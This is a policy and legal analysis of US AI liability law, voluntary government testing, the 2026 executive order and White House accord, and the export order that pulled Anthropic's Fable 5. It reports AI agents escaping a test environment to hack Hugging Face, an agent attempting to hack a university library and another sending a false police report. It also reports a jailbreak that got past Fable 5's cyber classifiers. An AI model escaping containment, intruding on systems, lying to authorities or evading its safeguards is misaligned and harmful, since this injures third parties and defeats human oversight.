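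The wording of a promise largely determines whether anyone can enforce it. Lawyers call a claim like "Safety is our highest priority" puffery because it is too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A promise like "We will not release a model that fails this test until we have added these safeguards" is specific enough to be shown false. In September 2026, AI executives signed commitments at the White House that listed controls and audits companies should adopt, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). A signatory that then advertised those audits without carrying them out could also face a legal claim.

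These laws leave a large gap because they punish companies for misleading people but generally let them change their policies. A developer that announces it will drop a test before dropping it has probably deceived nobody, and one that made no promises is even less likely to be liable. Deception law therefore helps hold a developer to its safety framework only while the developer keeps that framework. A statute could require the developer to have one.

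### Hacking by agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into computers, whether a person types the commands or uses an AI agent. The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without being told to. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI discovered this only days later.

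Most offences under the Act require intent or at least knowledge, and it is difficult to say who at OpenAI had either. According to Roll Call, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard designed for human offenders, could limit the use of criminal law against such attacks. He said the FTC Act and state tort law could support civil claims.

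Victims can sue a violator for damages under the 1986 Act if they meet certain conditions, such as a minimum loss. But Congress added a sentence that bars such suits for negligent software design. A platform attacked by an escaped agent would therefore have to prove something worse than carelessness or sue under state law, where it would face the rule on financial losses. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed amending the Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers whose agents commit cyberattacks.

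### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). They are asking a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026), and they are not seeking damages. If they won, it would mean that existing general law already restricts developers more than any of the 2026 bills would.

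The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers any unlawful business practice, a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law. The plaintiffs object to five practices, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists among them the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the development of superintelligence. By 13 November no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

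*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose lead plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, bases its factual case on the defendants' own statements and this year's incidents. It opens with the July escape, then describes an agent's attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a warning to investors about insurance that Anthropic filed two days before the complaint. In Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs present their case as an effort to stop systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

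Plaintiffs seeking a freeze on these facts would face several obstacles. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a nonprofit organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is challenging. The plaintiffs would then need to show that development itself is unlawful or unfair. Particular break-ins may well be unlawful or unfair, but a court can forbid unauthorised intrusions without forbidding the training of models.

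The defendants will probably also argue that the legislature has already dealt with the subject in SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and report incidents but bans nothing. Under a 1999 California Supreme Court decision, judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to condemn conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The argument isn't conclusive, because SB 53 regulates frontier development without expressly permitting it. It would be more persuasive alongside a doctrine that lets California judges decline such cases when a remedy would require them to make complex economic policy. An order to stop frontier development would require one trial judge to define a frontier model, decide what research may continue and supervise five of the country's largest AI developers.

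A baseline should therefore give the full freeze a probability of perhaps a few per cent. A narrower result is considerably more likely. The judge might let the claims about intrusions proceed, and the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about containment. General law would then provide information about developers' safety practices, which is also a main aim of the new state statutes.

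### Does existing law suffice?

The argument that general US law already makes developers take enough care has four premises: developers already owe a duty of care, victims can prove causation, developers can pay what they owe, and the prospect of paying makes them careful in advance. If all four hold, a statutory duty of care is mostly redundant, and it may do harm by fixing in 2026 a standard that judges would have improved.

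Ohm defended the premise about duty by calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new and complex situations. History supports him, since American courts in 1916 made car makers liable to drivers who had bought from a dealer, without waiting for a statute. *Garcia* suggests that judges will do the same for people who use chatbots. The doctrine is untested for harm to strangers, like the hospital's, and settlements keep it that way because defendants have good reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose. Ohm did not think the common law was sufficient, however. At the same hearing he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer would pay without proof of fault. LaCasse reports that he had in mind serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents.

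Causation is easiest to prove when an AI agent did the damage itself. For example, nobody disputes whose agents entered Hugging Face. If a person did the damage, the defendant can argue that the person would have done it without the model. A transcript helps to answer that argument if the developer hosted the model. If the model's weights were published, there may be no transcript, and causation would be very uncertain if a terrorist had consulted the model among many other sources.

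The premise that developers can pay fails for the largest harms. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. The expected saving is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is five times the cost. But a developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that in court, so its own expected saving is only $100 million, and skipping the safeguard is cheaper. If its lawyers think victims would win only half the time, the saving drops to $50 million, and the safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $400 billion in assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem and have studied it since the 1980s.

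Insurance, the usual reply, encourages care only up to the limit of the policy. Within that limit, an insurer that has to cover the loss will charge careless clients more and insist on precautions, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. But Anthropic itself has warned that the harm could exceed what insurers can cover, which undermines the reply for the disasters that worry legislators most.

Punitive damages can't help after a catastrophe, since the company would have no money left to pay them, but courts could award them earlier. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add them in cases of smaller harm, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. The July incident is the sort of near miss he had in mind. Judges would have to change the law considerably to do this, because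 most states reserve punitive damages for malice, fraud or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages.

The last premise is about timing, and courts can be extremely slow. In 2000, California counties and cities sued paint companies over lead in old houses, and the companies didn't settle until 2019. But lawsuits can deter companies before a verdict. Before any jury had heard a case, OpenAI introduced parental controls, about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025, while *Garcia* was pending. Legislators were also threatening both companies at the time, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the changes.

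On this evidence, the argument for relying on existing law is fairly good for injuries to people who use a hosted chatbot, because the harm is visible, records exist and the companies can afford the damages. It is weak for mass harm to people who never used the model, because the developer's duty to them is uncertain, their losses may be purely financial and the damages may exceed the defendant's assets. Defenders of existing law sometimes support their claim about mass harm with cases about injured users.

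### The liability proposals of 2026

Proposals in Congress for a statutory duty of care differ in what they would add to existing law. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing one that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators were also discussing a power to block releases and a bar on some state laws.

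The proposal's standard of reasonable steps largely repeats negligence law, but its enforcement differs. Nobody can sue for negligence until somebody has been harmed, whereas the secretary could act while the model was still in development, and the developer would have to produce evidence of compliance. This new duty to demonstrate compliance would be smaller for large developers in California, which already have to publish much of this material under SB 53.

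Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley also wants it to state that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill on 1 October as already introduced, while Roll Call and LaCasse wrote only of plans to introduce it.

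Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and it is harder to prove than negligence. For a patient injured when an agent shuts down a hospital, the bill's civil part could be less useful than the negligence claim she already has. It would help where negligence claims fail, if it let companies recover financial losses or got around the ban on suits over negligent software design. The criminal part restates existing law for a user who sends an agent to break into a bank. For a developer whose agent acts unprompted, it could create a new duty and give prosecutors a new power, depending on the state of mind they would have to prove. If the bill displaced state claims for ordinary negligence, it would reduce developers' liability.

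Representative Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October. The draft aims to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes its purpose as making it easier to sue for damages.

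Third parties can already sue, and strict product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. The draft would make these suits easier to win. A clause confirming that developers owe third parties a duty would settle the open question in the hospital case. A clause presuming that the agent's design caused the harm would help plaintiffs much more, because the developer would then have to disprove causation. *Barker* already shifts some of the burden in California design-defect suits by making the manufacturer justify the design, but only after the plaintiff has proved causation.

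Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The bill covers defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, from the law firm Leake & Andersson. Reason's critical article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's test as a failure to exercise reasonable care that is a proximate cause of the harm. Those are familiar tort rules. The Act would mostly restate them where judges follow *Garcia*, but it would create liability where judges treat a chatbot's output like a book.

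The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would displace some state AI laws, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks the bill's general savings clause, which preserves other law, may leave much of state consumer protection law in place (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

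| Proposal | Standard | Who would enforce it | Compared with general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' duty of care | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | The commerce secretary | Restated duty, new duty to show proof, new power |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness, plus criminal penalties for hacking | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Restated duty for users who hack through agents; possible new duty and power for developers |
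| CLAIM Act draft | Easier proof for third parties | Injured people | New power for courts if it relaxes an element of the claim; otherwise a restated duty |
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care and freedom from defects | Injured people | Restated duty where courts treat AI as a product; new duty elsewhere |

Democrats are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and liability for when they take control of both chambers in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). By the time Congress votes on any of them, the San Francisco judges may have decided whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI owed its users a duty of care. If they say yes to both, some duties in these bills that would have been new in 2026 will already be law in 2027, at least in California.

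## Voluntary testing before release and the executive orders that formalise it

General law mostly deals with harm after it has happened. Testing a model before release is an attempt to find dangers earlier, but no American statute requires developers to let the government do it. Since 2023, the practice has taken several legal forms in turn: a promise by companies, a reporting duty, signed agreements, an executive order and a White House accord.

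### Promises, then a reporting duty

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of commitments at the White House. One was to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not promise to let the government test the models. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues took effect, and the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The law firm Crowell expected them to be a foundation for future dealings with foreign governments and policymakers. US officials could enforce them only through the deception law that applies to any public promise.

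President Biden added a legal duty that October with Executive Order 14110. He directed the commerce secretary to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

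Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to bind private companies. One of its provisions lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. Wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly, but never finalised it.

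Biden's order was weaker than its supporters and critics tended to suggest. Developers had to hand over the results of tests they had run, but they did not have to run any, and officials gained no power to delay a release because of a bad result. The order added a reporting duty to existing law, using a power Congress had granted decades earlier in the Defense Production Act. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for military supply and industrial shortages, and no court had settled the point when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the duty but left the statute in place, so a later president could try the same route if Congress keeps renewing the Act.

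### The testing agreements

The government's own testing began under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, but no power to block a release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both.

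Trump's revocation of Order 14110 didn't affect these agreements, because they had never depended on it. His administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own. The agreements are now more than two years old despite carrying no penalties, while the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months even though it was backed by criminal penalties. One comparison is too little to support a general theory, but the agreements placed little burden on the companies and officials of both parties evidently wanted to see the models, so nobody had much reason to end them.

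A statute requiring developers to give CAISI early access would therefore formalise what five companies already do. It would impose a new duty on any other frontier developer, including Meta, which was not among the five in June 2026. It would also remove the five companies' freedom to withdraw, and how much that matters depends on how likely any of them is to do so.

### The June 2026 order, clause by clause

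The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) devotes one of its five sections to the scheme for frontier models. Most of the rest concerns the cyber defence of federal agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities. Trump gave the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department already had the testing agreements, but it is only one of the bodies those three must consult, through NIST.

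Those agencies must first build a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The state laws instead use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can work out its operation count before training begins, but it cannot look up a secret score. The score measures the ability that worries officials, which computation only approximates. But it measures only that ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens and was poor at hacking would not be covered.

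The agencies must also design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The 30-day period for government access comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe it as a period before public release. A developer following the whole sequence would give access to the government, then the partners, then the public, so the public might wait much longer than a month. A developer that plans to skip the partners has no date from which to count the 30 days. This applies to most companies that publish their weights, since they release to everyone at once.

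Trump also ruled out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the clause as a sign that the administration prefers cooperation to regulation. That is a fair political reading, but the clause changes almost nothing legally, because a president has no general power to create a licence for AI models without a statute. The clause also applies only to its own section, and another part of the order preserves every agency's existing authority. The export directive that took two Anthropic models offline ten days later was consistent with both provisions.

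| Clause | Effect on developers | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking and designation | None directly, since a covered model carries no legal duties | None yet, but a possible basis for a new power |
| Asking whether a model is covered | They may ask | None |
| Up to 30 days' government access | They may grant it | Formalised practice for the five with CAISI agreements; an invitation to others |
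| Joint choice of trusted partners | They may share the choice | Formalised practice, with a larger role for officials |
| No mandatory licensing | None | None, since no licence existed |
| Priority for prosecuting hacking with AI | None for lawful conduct | Restated duty |
| No enforceable rights | They cannot sue under the order if officials break its terms | None |

The headings left blank in the table matter when evaluating a later bill. If Congress attached a duty to the phrase "covered frontier model", the NSA's director would decide which companies had that duty, using tests the companies could not see. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden similarly write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

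### The draft that Trump shelved in May

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May and that the White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office. He cancelled the event because he disliked parts of the text. He said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026).

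The draft order gave the government up to 90 days for voluntary testing before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences between the draft and the signed order in the section on frontier models. The 90 days became 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order nearly identical to the draft, and Lennett agrees. That is true of the wording, but cutting the period by two-thirds is a large change to what officials expect of companies, even though both versions set only a maximum and let developers offer less time or none.

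PPC Land, a marketing trade site, describes the June order as a revival of the safety review Trump had abolished, because both he and Biden wanted the government to see powerful models before the public does. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instead contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

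Biden's order required companies to send reports but did not ask for their models. Trump's June order asks developers for their models. Officials could probably learn more from a developer that accepts this invitation in full than from the reports Biden's order required, but the June order requires nothing of a developer that declines.

### Trusted partners and Mythos Preview

The clause on trusted partners follows Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview two months earlier. The selected organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. No law required Anthropic to limit the release, and doing so presumably cost it a good deal of revenue.

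Such a release is meant to give defenders a head start. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade everyone to install them. Defenders who get the model some weeks early can use the delay to do this work. The benefit depends heavily on who is on the list, because an organisation outside it gets no early warning and faces the same attackers once comparable models become public.

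Anthropic drew up the access list for Mythos in April, but under the June order the developer and the government would draw it up together. For a developer already inclined to release in stages, this formalises existing practice and adds officials to the decision, though the developer can still refuse their advice. Officials already had influence over the list before the order. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the White House had resisted efforts to widen access to Mythos. Senior officials, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had reportedly become more involved in discussions about the model. The clause's effect should therefore be measured against a baseline in which the White House already had strong views on who should have access.

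Writing this down may help. A company that has to negotiate with officials by telephone doesn't know what they will ask for, whereas a written framework can at least set out who decides and how long they may take. It gives that certainty only to those who can read it, however. Pompilio's notice of the order in Lawfare refers readers to the publication's analysis of the draft, "AI Governance by Phone Call".

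### The unpublished August framework

The agencies had until 1 August, 60 days, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune could not tell whether officials were worried about national security or did not want outside experts to comment.

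On 9 September a coalition of advocates repeated the objection in a letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories welcomed the administration's efforts and asked it to release the framework and develop it in the open.

The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills it considers most dangerous. But officials could publish the procedure, including who may submit a model, how long the government may keep it, who sees it and how officials choose partners, without revealing any test questions. The AI Safety Institute published reports on its 2024 evaluations under the earlier testing agreements, and no evident harm followed.

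Some terms came out anyway. Fortune (2026) wrote on 6 August that the framework reportedly requires submitted models to be kept in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of access. Fortune also cited a report by the news site Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which seems to include the developer's own staff.

If that report is accurate, it changes how much developers give up by taking part. Developers use new models internally for months before release, mainly to write code and run experiments. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day freeze on internal use would take away about a quarter of the model's time as the company's best. The loss would be much smaller if the freeze covered only a final version that engineers had already replaced, or if "limited" meant that a few hundred people kept their access. Nobody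 outside the scheme can say whether either is true.

The secrecy also makes bills harder to compare. If a bill wrote the August framework into law, an outside analyst could not tell whether it formalised existing practice or added duties that no company has yet accepted. The best available approach is to give each reported term a probability, as with an untested legal power.

### The September accord

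On 29 September Trump and the heads of major AI companies met at the White House and signed a two-page document, including the signature page. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his new name for AI in general. The chief executives Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

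Nearly the whole text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
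2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

Large companies already run their finances in much this way, with accountants, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

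None of the four layers involves the government. The June order invites officials to examine the model itself, while the accord leaves this to the company and an auditor it chooses. The accord sets no deadline, does not require companies to publish the audits and includes no consequence for a company that stops. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

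Some layers add more than others. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) notes that the companies already take some of these steps. The largest developers already have formal internal controls, and California requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. The fourth layer formalises existing practice at OpenAI, whose board has had a safety committee since 2024, but it is a new commitment for any company without such a committee.

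Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, as Mascellino recounts. By signing the document, which includes a line about hacking, the companies took responsibility for unintended break-ins, which the federal hacking statute hardly covers. However, prosecutors cannot enforce the document.

The outside auditor is the largest addition. Illinois will require independent audits only from 2028, so a signatory that hired an auditor promptly would be more than a year ahead of the law. The value of the promise depends on the auditor, but the accord sets no standards for auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors as well as for the companies. In this view, a credible audit market protects the public, as well as careful auditors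 whose competitors charge less for poor work.

The writer has a business interest in such rules, but the argument is sound and has a precedent in accounting. American audit firms largely supervised one another until the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts for years. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms and set their standards. Auditors of AI controls have no equivalent board, and the field is young enough that two competent firms could reasonably disagree about what a good audit of a model's alignment would involve.

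Trump said he would name about ten people to watch over the arrangement. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The announcement alone doesn't give the group legal authority over companies, but its members hold offices with considerable powers, and Bessent's department also helps run the June framework.

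Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions of frontier governance open. Amodei said on the day of the signing that the means of dealing with the risks were "still under discussion". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not they were required to.

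That last assurance should affect the baseline for any later bill on audits. If all six companies keep their word, the bill adds little for them. If analysts think each company has a 70% chance of still employing a genuinely independent auditor in 2029, they should expect about four of the six to do so, and a bill that worked perfectly would add independent auditors at about two more. The signatories also gave the assurance while senators were negotiating compulsory rules, so whether they keep it may depend partly on those negotiations continuing.

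### How voluntary the testing is

Developers can decline the June framework without breaking the law, but four non-legal considerations affect whether these documents change how companies behave.

The government is a large customer, and it has shown that it will use its purchasing against a developer. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's tools, PYMNTS reported, while the company fought the Pentagon in court over whether officials could label it a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about the military's terms for using Claude, not testing, and the June order does not make contracts depend on participation. But an executive who had watched the dispute would hesitate to decline an invitation from the same administration. This pressure is strongest on companies that sell to the government or its contractors, and weak on developers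 with no federal business.

Expectations take effect more slowly. Nearly two years passed between the first testing agreements and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so a company could evidently stay out for a long time without obvious punishment. Each new participant makes staying out harder to explain to customers, insurers and eventually juries. The June order may have sped up that process simply by giving testing the president's endorsement.

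A developer that hands over an unreleased model is trusting officials with one of its most valuable secrets. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, but it also states that it gives nobody enforceable rights. The developer would have to rely on older law, such as the federal statute that makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, or on whatever terms it signed. The secrecy also removes the public's usual check on corporate promises. If a company announced that it had completed the government's process, customers could not compare the claim with the framework's requirements, and a deception case would be hard to start.

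Smaller developers have the strongest complaint about voluntary testing. Much of the cost of taking part, such as a secure facility, legal work and staff who can deal with the NSA, is the same for every company. If that cost were $3 million a model, it would be 0.015% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 6% for one that earns $50 million. Fortune found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would move to closed products that looked government-approved. A voluntary scheme can therefore hurt a company that has no practical way to join, if buyers treat joining as a mark of quality.

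The argument has limits, since the covered models are supposed to be the most dangerous at hacking, and few small companies train those. The case for early review would be stronger for an open-weight model that qualified than for any hosted one, because nobody can recall published weights. The framework's reported terms seem to suit hosted models, which officials could most easily stop after release.

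Participation is still voluntary. A developer could refuse, and some did for years. The June order and the accord probably make testing and auditing considerably more likely at the six or seven largest American developers but have almost no effect on anyone else. Even that effect could fade quickly under a president with other interests.

### Bills that would compel testing

Two proposals would make this testing mandatory. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed requiring developers to give the government 45 days' access to their models. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the accord. Warner's period falls between the 30 days in the signed order and the 90 in the shelved draft, which suggests that the parties disagree more about whether a company may decline a review than about how long it should take.

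Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which has experience of classified work from running the national nuclear laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and supply information on request, including the weights. Those that did not comply could not lawfully deploy their models and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. As drafted, the bill would not require a model to pass the tests before release.

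Compulsory access would be a new duty for any company without a testing agreement. For the five that have one, it would largely formalise what they already do, but under either bill they would lose the ability to negotiate over timing, staff access and the handling of weights, and to leave if they dislike the terms. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also give officials a new power to go to court if a company refused.

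The main argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary testing reaches developers that are already fairly careful, while the danger may well come from a company that is in a hurry or short of money and would not volunteer. A statute would also remain in force after the change of president in January 2029 and would be less affected by disputes between a company and an administration.

Opponents have two serious replies. First, companies that cooperate voluntarily may tell testers more than the law could make them tell. American aviation officials promise pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes for the same reason. Second, if a model could help hospitals repair their software, a 45-day wait would leave them exposed, while foreign developers that publish comparable weights would not have to wait. This second reply is weaker when trusted partners can use the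 model during the review, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not provide for this.

Even when testers find something alarming, the developer makes the final decision about release under the CAISI agreements, the June order and the accord. Officials who wanted to overrule that decision would need authority from another source.

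## The government's existing power to stop a release

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export control law for the power to stop a release when he issued an order against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. He lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. Bills that would let officials block a model are therefore hard to compare with existing law, because the existing power worked the first time officials used it but a court might reject it the next time.

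### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

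Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, which required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone before midnight.

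Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 blocked (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for organisations that officials had approved. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

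By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires such approval, and Trump's order of 2 June had disclaimed it.

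### Two accounts of the vulnerability

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused.

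According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested the reported prompts on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

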